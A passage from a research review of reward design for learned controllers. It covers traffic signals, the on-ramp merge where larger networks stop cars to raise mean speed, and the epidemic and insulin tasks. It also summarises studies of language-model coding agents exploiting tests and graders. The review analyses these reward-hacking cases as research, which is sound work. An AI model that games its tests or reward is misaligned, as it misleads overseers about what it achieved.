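A second experiment mixed cars with trucks, buses and motorcycles, and used a reward that weighted each vehicle's speed by its mass. A moving bus adds 60 times as much to this reward as a motorcycle at the same speed, regardless of how many people are on board. Emissions were 12.5 kg with this reward and 12.8 kg with the change-in-waiting reward. The spreads were 5 kg or more, so the experiment shows no difference between the two rewards.

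### A held green and the trips that never finished

With the waiting-time reward, the average wait was 320 seconds. Flickering is an unlikely cause, because a signal that changed constantly would slow traffic on both roads. But the trips that finished took only 22.6 seconds, about half as long as under the controllers that let nearly all vehicles through, so these vehicles can hardly have met a red light.

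The other figures also suggest that the controller held one phase and kept the other road at red. It served 381 vehicles, a little over half of the speed controller's 664, which is roughly what one of two equally busy roads would supply. The average queue differed by at most a tenth of a vehicle across the three seeds, even though the traffic was random. That would happen if the lanes at the red light filled up early and had no room for more vehicles.

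This explanation has two problems. The maximum green of 50 seconds should have prevented a permanent green, so either the simulator did not enforce it or the controller gave the other road only brief greens. In the mixed-traffic experiment, the waiting-time controller also served few vehicles, but its finished trips were slow, at 62 seconds. Confirming what happened would require a record of the phases.

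The 22.6-second average travel time under the waiting-time reward is more likely a result of survivorship bias than a real advantage, because SUMO leaves unfinished trips, the worst cases, out of the average. Mundane and colleagues treat it as a real advantage gained in exchange for longer queues. If the 283 vehicles that this controller failed to serve had each spent 320 seconds on the road, including them would raise the average from 22.6 seconds to about 149. The low travel times for the two hand-written rules probably have the same cause.

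The bias gets worse as traffic gets heavier, because more trips remain unfinished. Koohy and colleagues wanted enough traffic to separate their rewards without making this bias too large, so they compromised on 1.5 times the normal level. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, avoided the problem by dividing the total time that all vehicles spent standing by the number that departed, so that a stranded vehicle raises the average.

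### Rewards with the same best policy

The waiting-time and change-in-waiting rewards have the same best policy if they define waiting the same way, yet Mundane and colleagues measured average waits of 320 seconds with the first and 4.4 seconds with the second. If the definitions match, the difference must come from how the controllers learned.

One likely cause is the difference in scale between the rewards. If the waiting measure settles at 320, the discounted sum of penalties at γ = 0.99 approaches −32,000, compared with −320 for the change-in-waiting reward. The researchers used the same learning rate for all rewards to make the comparison fair, but a rate that works for values in the hundreds may fail for values in the tens of thousands.

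The network's inputs are another possible cause. The network received the density and queue length of each lane but not how long the vehicles had waited, so it could not distinguish between two junctions with the same queues but very different waiting penalties.

The two definitions may also differ, although Mundane and colleagues use the same symbol for both. They credit the change-in-waiting reward to a group whose 2018 paper also counted vehicles that had left, which in effect makes it a queue reward. This would explain why the change-in-waiting and queue controllers had the same average queue and served almost the same number of vehicles.

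Cabrejas Egea and colleagues compared rewards based on each measure with rewards based on the change in that measure at their junction in Greater Manchester. They trained ten networks for each reward, kept the best, and tested it in 100 simulations at each of three traffic levels. The highest level was slightly above the junction's capacity. The table gives the average time vehicles spent stopped, in seconds.

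| Reward or rule | 1,714 vehicles an hour | 2,117 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Change in queue | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Delay (shortfall from full speed) | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Average speed times demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
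| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest-queue rule | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated signal | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Here the change version did worse than the plain one in most comparisons, the reverse of what Mundane and colleagues found. If one version had a better optimum, it should do better in both experiments, so the reversal is easier to explain if the two versions differ mainly in how well a particular network can learn from them.

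Keeping only the best of ten networks shows what a reward can achieve when training goes well, but it hides how often training fails. The published figures for a demand-adjusted delay reward, including the spreads, exactly match those for the queue reward. This is probably a copying error, so the table here omits the demand-adjusted row.

The longest-queue rule shows excessive switching most clearly in this experiment. It did well in light traffic but poorly in heavy traffic. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues explain that it cut greens short and wasted too much time in transitions, as the calculation for a rule that ignores lost time predicts. The best learned controller avoided this. When they watched it in the simulator, it seemed to have learned when to serve a large queue and when to avoid losing time to a signal change.

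### Aligned with the goal but hard to learn from

In *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) studied the difference between a reward that leads away from the true objective and one that a network cannot learn. Their true objective was low carbon dioxide emissions. They trained deep Q-networks at a simulated two-phase junction, with a decision every 5 seconds, 2 seconds of yellow and a discount factor of 0.99. For each reward function, they measured how closely each training episode's reward tracked its emissions.

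The experiments used Kendall's rank correlation to compare reward with emissions across every pair of episodes. The correlation is −1 if the episode with the higher reward always has lower emissions, and +1 if that episode always has higher emissions.

| Reward | Correlation with emissions | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.000 | Emissions stayed fairly high |
| Short queues and little braking | −0.893 | Lowest emissions |
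| High speed | −0.832 | Low emissions |
| Short queues | −0.361 | Some reduction |
| Little braking | +0.505 | No reduction |

The emission reward is the emissions with the sign reversed, so it matches the goal of cutting emissions exactly. The network trained on it improved only during the first episode. The network trained on speed ended with lower emissions, so it would have scored better on the emission reward than the network trained to maximise that reward. A wrong optimum therefore cannot explain the emission-trained network's poor result.

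The braking reward failed in the opposite way. As training raised the reward, emissions tended to rise too. Schumacher and colleagues do not describe the signal's behaviour, but holding one phase would be an easy way to reduce braking. Vehicles on the green road would not need to slow down, and those at the red light would brake once and then stand with their engines running. If this happened, it was a form of reward hacking in which the controller starved one road of green time.

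They derive two tests from these cases. A reward is informative if training gets within a chosen distance of the best value any of their networks achieved on it. It is expressive if its correlation with emissions is −0.30 or lower. Only the speed reward and the combined queue and braking reward passed both tests. The braking reward was only informative, and the emission and queue rewards were only expressive.

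In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reward Definitions in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control*, Jansen (2020) named alignment and learnability as the two most important factors in choosing a reward. Jansen wanted a high average speed over the whole simulation and tried rewards based on waiting, delay, increases in speed, hard braking and light changes. Combining waiting time with increases in speed gave the best and most stable results.

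The tests are useful for diagnosis but have limits. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary. The "best value" is only the best that any of their own networks reached, so a reward that no network learns well from could still be classed as informative. The correlation covers only behaviour that occurred in training, so a stronger learner might find a policy that raises both the reward and emissions.

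Their training settings also suggest a cause that neither test would detect. A deep Q-network estimates future rewards with an older copy of itself, called the target network. Schumacher and colleagues refreshed this copy every 10,000 steps and trained for about 21,800, so it was refreshed only twice. Before the first refresh, the copy held random starting values, and the network could learn only the reward for the next 5 seconds. Each refresh extended this by roughly one decision, or 5 seconds. By this estimate, the network never learned to account for rewards more than about 15 seconds ahead, whatever its discount factor.

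A horizon that short could explain why the emission reward failed. Vehicles burn more fuel pulling away than standing still, so giving a green light to a waiting queue raises emissions at first and lowers them only later. The queue reward has a similar problem, because changing phase loses time before it clears any vehicles. The difficulty of learning from these rewards may therefore be partly due to the short horizon. Refreshing the target network more often would test this.

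Schumacher and colleagues also varied the weights in two combined rewards, training six networks for each of nine settings. When the reward combined queue and braking, equal weights gave the lowest emissions under both steady and varying traffic, and weights close to either extreme did little better than a single measure. They suggest that the braking term made it harder to learn the task too quickly and that the queue term supplied the link to emissions that braking lacked. A simpler possibility is that the braking term penalizes phase changes, which a queue reward does not do.

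When the reward combined queue and speed, the network did well only if the weight on the queue was zero or close to zero. Each measure favours lower emissions on its own, so a bad optimum for their sum would be surprising. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet predict which combinations will work.

### Rewarding the number of vehicles served

Rewarding a controller for each vehicle that gets through the junction gave the worst results in two experiments. In Manchester, vehicles waited 28 seconds in light traffic with this throughput reward, compared with 6 or 7 seconds with most other rewards. Alsaqabi got a similar result at a simulated junction in Kuwait, using a PPO controller that set the length of each green between 15 and 60 seconds in a fixed order of four phases. The full reward combined vehicles served with penalties for queue length and waiting time. Alsaqabi then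 removed one or both penalties.

| Reward | Average delay (s) | Average queue (vehicles) |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, queue and waiting | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Throughput and queue | 30.7 | 12.9 |
| Throughput and waiting | 32.7 | 13.7 |
| Throughput only | 76.6 | 30.0 |
| Fixed timing plan | 49.1 | 20.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated signal | 41.9 | 17.5 |

Alsaqabi concludes that without a measure of congestion, the controller had no useful basis for allocating green time. A more specific reason may be that the junction had room for all its traffic. The fixed plan, the actuated signal and the full-reward controller each served about 36,225 vehicles a day, within five of one another, so total throughput is almost no help in judging which controller is better.

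The discount then favors long greens, because it applies to each decision rather than each second. At the average flow, about 7.5 vehicles pass during a 15-second green and the yellow that follows, compared with about 26 for a 60-second green and its yellow. The total over the whole day is the same for either green length, but longer greens bring more reward per decision. A learner rewarded only for throughput should therefore choose the longest greens it can.

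The measured delay fits this explanation. Four 60-second greens, each followed by 3 seconds of yellow, make a 252-second cycle in which each movement goes 192 seconds without green. Evenly spaced vehicles would wait an average of 192²/(2 × 252), or 73 seconds, ignoring the time queues take to clear. Alsaqabi measured 76.6 seconds. The paper does not report the green times this controller chose, so the match is only suggestive.

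In Manchester, the same reward might have had the opposite effect, leading the controller to change phase too often. The reward counted vehicles per decision. Extending a green took 0.6 seconds and let through very few vehicles, while a phase change took much longer but still counted as one decision. The effect may be small, because a reward that penalized delay since the last decision should have the opposite bias, and it did well.

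Alsaqabi reports very little variation across five seeds, but lists them as evaluation seeds. The five runs may only test one trained network on different random traffic, in which case the results don't show how reliably each reward trains a good controller.

### Averages that favour busy movements

Lee, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Effects analysis of reward functions on reinforcement learning for traffic signal control*, examined how delay is distributed across traffic movements. They simulated two neighbouring junctions in Seoul, each with eight movements, and used a policy-gradient method to divide a fixed signal cycle among the movements. Each action could change a green time by at most 5%. The fixed cycle and this limit prevent flickering, but the controller can still neglect a movement.

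They compared three rewards. The first gave 1 point whenever the average delay per vehicle fell and 0 otherwise. The second did the same after dividing each movement's total delay by its number of lanes. The third also rewarded an even spread of delay, measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₈ pᵢ

where pᵢ is movement i's share of the total delay. H is 1 if all eight movements share the delay equally and 0 if one movement bears all of it. The controller earned 3 points if delay fell and H rose.

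If a three-lane road and a one-lane road carry the same traffic per lane, an extra second of green on the wider road releases three times as many vehicles, so the first reward favours it. At the busier times, the controller trained with this reward gave green to the movements with the most traffic and let queues grow on the others. At the Dogok Station junction, the average queue was 114 metres with the first reward, 77 with the second and 71 with the third. The standard deviation fell from 61 metres to 22 and then 18.

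Favouring the wider road is correct if the operator only wants to minimise total delay, but a mistake if the operator also wants to protect the smaller movements. Comparing queues in metres is biased towards the second and third rewards, because a 100-metre queue across three lanes holds three times as many vehicles as one in a single lane. The number of vehicles passing is fairer evidence that these rewards helped overall. At Dogok, it rose by 10.2% over fixed timing with those two rewards and by 9.0% with the first.

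Lee and colleagues first tested the three rewards with the real minimum green of 40 seconds for through traffic, and the results differed by less than 3%. The larger differences appeared after they lowered the minimum to 20 seconds. The limits on timing mattered more than the choice of reward at these junctions.

All three reward functions have a flaw that the study did not examine, which is that they reward a fall in delay but subtract nothing for a rise. For example, a controller that keeps delay at its minimum of 40 seconds receives no reward. One that lets delay jump to 50 seconds and then lowers it to 45, 42 and 40 receives three rewards and can repeat the cycle. The ordinary change-in-delay reward avoids this because the penalty for the rise cancels the rewards for the later falls. Lee and colleagues do not report that any controller exploited the flaw.

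### Experiments that count phase changes

None of these comparisons includes a count of phase changes for each reward. The closest measurement comes from *HumanLight*, which varied the discount factor and kept the reward the same. Its reward is pressure measured in people instead of vehicles. The experiment used a corridor of three junctions, where each phase change lost 5 seconds.

| Discount factor | Changes per hour, heavy traffic | Changes per hour, light traffic | Average vehicle delay, heavy traffic (s) |
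|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 144 | 92.6 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 151 | 70.5 |
| 0.6 | 122 | 151 | 61.1 |
| 0.9 | 149 | 175 | 65.4 |

The most short-sighted controller changed phase least often and had the longest delays. *HumanLight* attributes this to lost time, as in the calculation for the two-approach junction. Going from 0.6 to 0.9 added 27 phase changes an hour and slightly increased delay. This might be a sign of too much switching, but the difference is smaller than the spread between runs.

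One observation in *HumanLight* does link the reward to frequent phase changes. Because the reward counts people, a full bus can outweigh many cars. When relatively few people shared vehicles, the junctions with the most conflicting bus routes changed phase more often to let buses through, and stopped cars built up on the other approaches. The longest queues there exceeded those of a controller that counted vehicles, though they stayed far below what the roads could hold. People's average delay still fell, so the longer queues were acceptable by the designers' goal.

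*HumanLight* also tested the effect of excluding vehicles too far away to use the green. One version counted only vehicles that could reach the junction before the next decision. This cut average vehicle delay from 68 seconds to 61 on 300-metre roads, and from 116 seconds to 60 on 800-metre roads. The test changed the controller's inputs as well as its reward, so the gain may not come from the reward alone.

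### Where the studies agree and clash

The experiments disagree most about speed rewards. These did best in Manchester and well in the experiments of Mundane and Schumacher and their colleagues. All of these experiments used a single junction. Koohy and colleagues tested 11 rewards on their network based on Ingolstadt, running each 20 times, and compared them with MOVA, a commercial system common in Britain. There, speed rewards did worst by a wide margin. The table gives the average wait in seconds.

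| Reward or system | Normal traffic | 1.5 times normal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, scaled by the longest wait | 28.8 | 174.4 |
| Waiting time | 33.6 | 185.5 |
| Longest wait times queue length | 40.9 | 117.6 |
| Queue | 66.6 | 320.4 |
| MOVA | 163.0 | 219.6 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 652.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,380.3 |

Survivorship bias cannot explain the speed result, because leaving out stranded vehicles would have made it look better. Koohy and colleagues suspect that each controller performed poorly because neighbouring controllers determined how much traffic reached it, and that quiet junctions were affected most.

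Averaging speeds may also encourage starvation. If 5 cars pass at 14 metres per second while 20 stand still, the mean speed is 2.8 metres per second. With 40 standing still, it is 1.6. Doubling the queue lowers the mean by only 1.2, and each further car lowers it by less than the one before. A queue reward instead subtracts the same amount for every queued car, and a waiting-time reward subtracts more the longer each car is held. This weakness would matter more in a network where queues can block other junctions than at a single junction with moderate traffic.

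The pressure reward also did badly, although earlier studies found it worked well on grids and main roads. Koohy and colleagues suggest that their European street layout did not suit it. Their formula may also have contributed. As printed, it subtracts the traffic on both incoming and outgoing roads, but the text describes a difference between the two. If they used the difference without taking its absolute value, a junction would gain reward by filling the roads beyond it.

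Results for waiting-time rewards conflict almost as strongly. These rewards did best in Ingolstadt but worst among the learned controllers tested by Mundane and colleagues. The inputs may explain some of this, since Koohy and colleagues gave each controller the total waiting time at its junction. The Manchester results are less clear. The controllers there received no waiting times, and the stopped-time reward did poorly in heavy traffic. However, that reward covered only the time since the last decision, and the inputs included a 12-second history of the lanes.

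The queue reward rarely performs best, but it rarely fails badly. It beat the conventional signals in Manchester and in normal traffic in Ingolstadt, but lost to MOVA when traffic was heavier. Researchers still use it. *HALight* (2026), for example, penalises the number of waiting vehicles on all incoming lanes. Koohy and colleagues attribute the reward's weakness to a tendency to favour the busiest direction and leave drivers on the cross street waiting. Lee and colleagues found the same neglect with average delay. Both groups identified a fault closer to starvation than to flickering.

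## Simulated merging, epidemics and insulin: experiments that vary the power of the learner

The signal experiments kept the learner the same and changed the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, instead trained stronger and stronger learners on the same flawed reward. A stronger learner should do better at the intended task if the reward is merely hard to learn from, and worse if the reward has the wrong optimum.

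### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues sort flawed rewards into three types and illustrate each with traffic. In a misweighting, the proxy contains the right quantities but weights them wrongly. Suppose the operator wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions. A proxy that gives acceleration too little weight will allow too much pollution.

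In an ontological misspecification, the designer uses the wrong concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of average commute time. In a scope misspecification, the designer measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. A signal controller that counts only the queues on its own approaches has the same fault.

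The experiments used nine proxy rewards in four simulated tasks. The controller drives some of the cars on a highway, sets COVID restrictions for a city, gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or plays the Atari game Riverraid.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on acceleration | Weights | No | No |
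| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Too little weight on smooth flying | Weights | No | No |
| Atari | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
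| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly at some network size. Pan and colleagues designed the flaws in these proxies, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong. The four harmless cases show that a controller can maximise a visibly imperfect reward without lowering the true one.

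### Four ways to strengthen a learner

They measured a learner's strength mainly by network size. They changed the width and depth of the networks, which varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the cases where the true reward fell, larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

They also varied training time in Riverraid, using a proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth flying. The true reward rose and then fell as training continued. The table, which apparently records the effect of network size, still lists this proxy as harmless. A proxy that does no harm with a larger network may therefore still do harm with longer training.

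The third measure was the precision of the controller's actions. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. With finer steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. The fourth measure was the quality of the controller's information. In the epidemic task, more random testing of the population left the proxy reward about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

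These last two results don't fit the simple account in which a stronger learner gains proxy reward at the expense of the true objective, because the proxy reward barely changed. They look more like the ties that can make a signal flicker. Rounding also turns very small accelerations into zero, which may have reduced jitter and directly improved the true reward, since that reward penalises acceleration. If so, part of the effect came from smoother driving and not from a weaker learner.

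### The car that stops on the ramp

The best-known of the nine cases takes place where an on-ramp joins a highway. Simulated human drivers travel as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. For each car it drives, the network receives the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it chooses an acceleration.

The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all vehicles. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the terms of both rewards for a later version of the task. Both give the same weights to acceleration and headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, so they differ only in the speed and commute-time terms.

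Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size instead stopped their cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway no longer had to make room, and because they greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose. The average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations, which is a form of starvation.

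A longer horizon would not fix this problem, because blocking the ramp keeps the average speed high for as long as the blocking lasts. A far-sighted learner therefore has at least as much reason to block the ramp as a short-sighted one.

The effect of network size is harder to explain, because stopping a car takes no skill. Pan and colleagues' example of a well-behaved network for this task has a single hidden layer of four units, and even that network should be able to brake constantly. So the small networks could probably have represented the blocking policy, but training did not lead them to it. If so, the size at which behaviour changed may depend on training details such as the learning rate, and it would be unwise to treat any particular size as safe. Pan and colleagues also caution that a larger network is not always more capable.

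### What a mean over vehicles hides

The average can improve while a few people are stranded. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, all with 1,500 metres to go.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 25 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Mean speed | 24.5 m/s | 27.3 m/s |
| Mean journey time | 61 s | 73 s after five minutes, and rising |

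Stopping the ramp cars raises the reward by 11%, but two of the 22 cars never arrive. Each further minute they are stopped adds more than 5 seconds to the mean journey time, without limit. This also suggests why the true reward can fall so abruptly. Merging and stopping are distinct behaviours, and a learner that becomes just good enough to prefer stopping greatly increases commute time for a modest gain in speed.

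Blocking the merge raises the mean speed when the total speed gained on the highway exceeds the total lost on the ramp. Here 20 highway cars gain 5 units each, or 100 in total, and 2 ramp cars lose 20 each, or 40 in total. With five cars on the ramp, the gain and loss would be equal, and with more than five, merging would give the higher mean. The reward therefore fails when the stranded group is small compared with the traffic it would slow down by merging.

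This condition helps to resolve a conflict over mean speed as a reward. Mundane and colleagues proposed speed as a replacement for delay-based rewards, whereas Pan and colleagues treat commute time as the true objective and speed as a flawed stand-in for it. Both sets of results can be right. If two roads at a junction carry similar traffic, holding one at red stops about half the vehicles, which shows up in any average over vehicles. A busy main road crossed by a quiet side street is more like the merge, since serving the side street means stopping the main road. The single-intersection experiments in which speed rewards did well do not rule out that a signal with no maximum green could leave a very quiet approach unserved.

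A different formula can help. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use a traffic reward whose main term squares each vehicle's shortfall from a target speed v* before adding:

score = 1 − √(Σ(v* − vᵢ)²) / (v*√N)

where N is the number of vehicles and the score cannot go below 0. With a target of 30 metres per second, merging scores 0.81 in the invented example and stopping scores 0.70, so the ranking is now correct. A large enough majority still defeats it. If 200 highway cars each had to slow by 5 metres per second to let the two in, stopping would again score higher.

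### Restrictions before the epidemic is visible

In the epidemic task, the controller receives test results every simulated day but not the true number of infections. It can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, which has five stages. Pan and colleagues used a simulator with population and infection data from Austin, Texas. Their proxy reward counted the health and economic costs but not the political cost of restrictions imposed without an obvious reason.

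Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. Acting early kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did well on health and the economy. But they did worse on the true reward because they tightened restrictions while there were few public signs of infection.

How bad this is depends on the price of political cost. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill write out one version of the full reward:

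r = −10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|

C is the share of the population in critical condition, s is the stage from 0 to 4, and Δs is the change in stage. P is zero unless the controller moves up a stage while infections, including critical cases and deaths, are below 0.5% of the population. In that case, P rises to 1 as infections approach zero.

One tightening with no infections therefore carries a penalty of 10 points, the same as 100 days at the strictest stage or one day on which the entire population is critically ill. A public health official could reasonably reject that weighting and prefer the larger network's policy. The experiment shows that a learner will sacrifice whatever the proxy omits, but here the harm comes largely from a weight that the designers chose.

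The last term is a small penalty for each change of stage. Liu and colleagues list a similar penalty in both the proxy and the true reward, so the proxy already discourages flickering, at least in these later versions. The merge and insulin tasks do not test flickering either. The merge policy fails by blocking, and the insulin policy fails by giving more treatment than the patient can afford. Pan and colleagues' results support the general claim that optimising a flawed reward harder can make outcomes worse, but they are not evidence that delay or queue rewards cause frequent switching.

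### Insulin, and which number counts as true

Every five minutes, the insulin controller receives the patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the past four hours and decides how much insulin to give. Pan and colleagues rewarded it for lowering a medical measure of risk. They used the expected cost of treatment as the true objective, taking the point of view of a patient with little money.

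Larger networks lowered the risk but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low blood sugar at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger network must have used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevented.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the roles, with health risk as the true objective and cost as the proxy. The controller saved money but let glucose levels go far outside the healthy range.

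Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill's cost formula for the same simulator suggests how that can happen. It charges $0.32 per unit of insulin and about 13 cents for each five-minute reading below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the threshold for low blood sugar. It adds an enormous penalty if the patient dies but charges nothing for high blood sugar. A controller can therefore save money by withholding insulin as long as the patient survives.

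The two versions of the task use the same two goals, health risk and cost, but produce opposite failures, over-treatment in one and under-treatment in the other. Rewarding either goal is a misspecification only when the operator wants the other one.

### Why a positive correlation gives little protection

A proxy reward that usually rises and falls with the true objective can still lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards over 30 simulated runs of each network, once before 1% of training was complete and again when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower in the trained networks but remained strongly positive in most cases, and reward hacking still occurred.

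Only the merge with mean speed had a negative correlation, and its hacking was among the worst. So the most famous example does not support the study's claim of positive correlation, which is based on the other tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues got a different result for the same pair of rewards. They measured the correlation while the controlled cars copied a standard model of human driving, and found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so speed and commute time rarely or never conflicted in this data. The correlation breaks down only when a learner behaves in ways that no driver does, so an engineer who checked mean speed against recorded traffic would probably have approved it as a reward.

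### Replications, and whether size matters

Laidlaw and colleagues trained controllers on the three practical tasks again, with five random seeds for each, mainly to test methods that keep a learner close to a trusted policy. The table gives the median true reward without these methods. All values are penalties, so closer to zero is better. The existing policies imitate a model of human driving, a mix of hand-written and real government strategies, and a conventional insulin controller.

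| Task | Existing policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

Training on the proxy made the merge about 25 times worse than imitating human drivers did. The last column shows that reinforcement learning could solve all three tasks when the reward was right. The tasks were therefore not too hard to learn, and the likely fault is the proxy's optimum. Few of the signal experiments separate these two explanations so clearly.

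The replication did not test the effect of network size. Laidlaw and colleagues used one network design per task and tuned their settings to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no remedy was applied. Their results therefore confirm that these proxies can fail badly, but do not show how often a designer with ordinary settings would encounter the failure.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, kept the same network sizes but reduced the training. For insulin, the settings imply a cut from about 50 million simulated steps to 1.5 million. The controller still sacrificed the patient's health to save money, so this failure evidently doesn't require a very long training run. The epidemic controller failed differently from Pan and colleagues' larger networks. It kept restrictions high while infections were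 low, instead of acting early to keep the average level down.

The starting weights also mattered. In all three tasks, the 2025 experiments began training from a copy of the existing policy. In a fourth task, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, hacking did not appear when training began this way, so the researchers used random starting weights instead.

They then corrected the flawed rewards, using simulated judgements about which of two runs was better, and trained on the corrected rewards for longer than before. Performance held up or improved in the merging and epidemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. This gives some support to Pan and colleagues' finding that more training can be harmful, though in only one of the three tasks and with a reward that had already been partly corrected.

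The claim that larger networks hack more therefore still rests, for control tasks, on the original experiments. Recent work on language models gives mixed results. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on long programming tasks, found that more capable models exploited their tests less, although the problem did not disappear. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, but its largest, with 32 billion parameters, still hacked in 11.9% of cases even with the paper's improved reward and clean data. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters came to exploit a weak grader at similar rates. By contrast, the coding experiments in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) showed visible hacking only above a certain model size, which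 is the closest parallel to the abrupt shifts that Pan and colleagues found.

These results are weak evidence about vehicles or insulin pumps. Language models learn much about what people want before reinforcement learning begins, and larger ones usually learn more. A control network typically has only its reward and its starting policy to learn from, so extra capacity is less likely to bring it closer to the operator's intentions.

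Pan and colleagues, who also tested detectors for misbehaving policies, argued that abrupt shifts come with little warning and that extrapolating from smaller networks would miss them. *SimHack* (2026), however, presents a method for predicting, before the full training run, when detectable hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and learning rates. The method was tested on models that respond to prompts. Checking whether it works for the simulated merge would require training runs at many network sizes, as in the original study.

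## Robots and buildings: measured oscillation in learned controllers

Learned controllers for drones, robot arms and cooling plants can also change their outputs too often. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues measured this problem on a four-rotor drone in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020). One neural-network controller followed the pilot's commands about as well as a conventional controller but drew almost three times as much current.

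A traffic signal loses time at every change, so some of the harm from flickering appears in the queues that the reward counts. But a drone can stay steady while its motor speeds up and slows down hundreds of times a second, so a reward based only on steadiness does not reflect any harm from the motor's oscillation.

### Why tracking rewards leave rapid changes free

Many robot controllers learn from a reward based on tracking error, the gap between what the machine does and what the operator asked for. Suppose a motor has a response time of 50 milliseconds. One controller holds the command at 50% of full power, and another alternates between 20% and 80% every millisecond. The motor averages out the alternation, so its speed strays by only about 0.3% of the full range, and the two controllers earn nearly the same tracking reward. But if the current follows the command, the alternating controller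 produces 36% more heat, because heating grows with the square of the current.

Adding motor temperature to the reward may not help, because motors heat up slowly. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), an extra 10 watts of heating raises the temperature of a legged robot's motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees in the long run. A penalty on the current temperature is therefore hard to learn from, even though temperature matters. The robot's designers instead penalised the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way.

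### Bang-bang control

A bang-bang controller uses only the extremes of its range, such as full heat and no heat. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when this is optimal. They consider machines whose state s changes in proportion to the control a, which lies between −1 and 1:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

By a standard result called Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best control at each moment maximises

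σa − c(a)

where c(a) is the cost of using the control and σ is the value of its effect on the future. If the control costs nothing, this expression is a straight line in a, and its highest point is at one end. A cost proportional to a, such as a fixed price per unit of heat, changes the slope but keeps the line straight. If the cost is |a|, so that pushing either way costs the same, the best control is 1, 0 or −1. With a cost of a², the expression becomes a curve that peaks at a = σ/2, and partial outputs can be best.

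Bang-bang control can involve very little switching. The fastest way to move a 1-kilogram mass by 1 metre, starting and ending at rest, with a force of at most 1 newton, is to push forwards at full force for 1 second and then backwards at full force for 1 second, so the force switches only once.

Once the mass arrives, a controller limited to full force in either direction can hold it in place only by alternating between the two. Seyde and colleagues note that where σ stays at zero, a bang-bang solution may need to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which engineers call chattering. A digital controller cannot switch infinitely often because it acts only at fixed intervals.

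### A thermostat with no dead band

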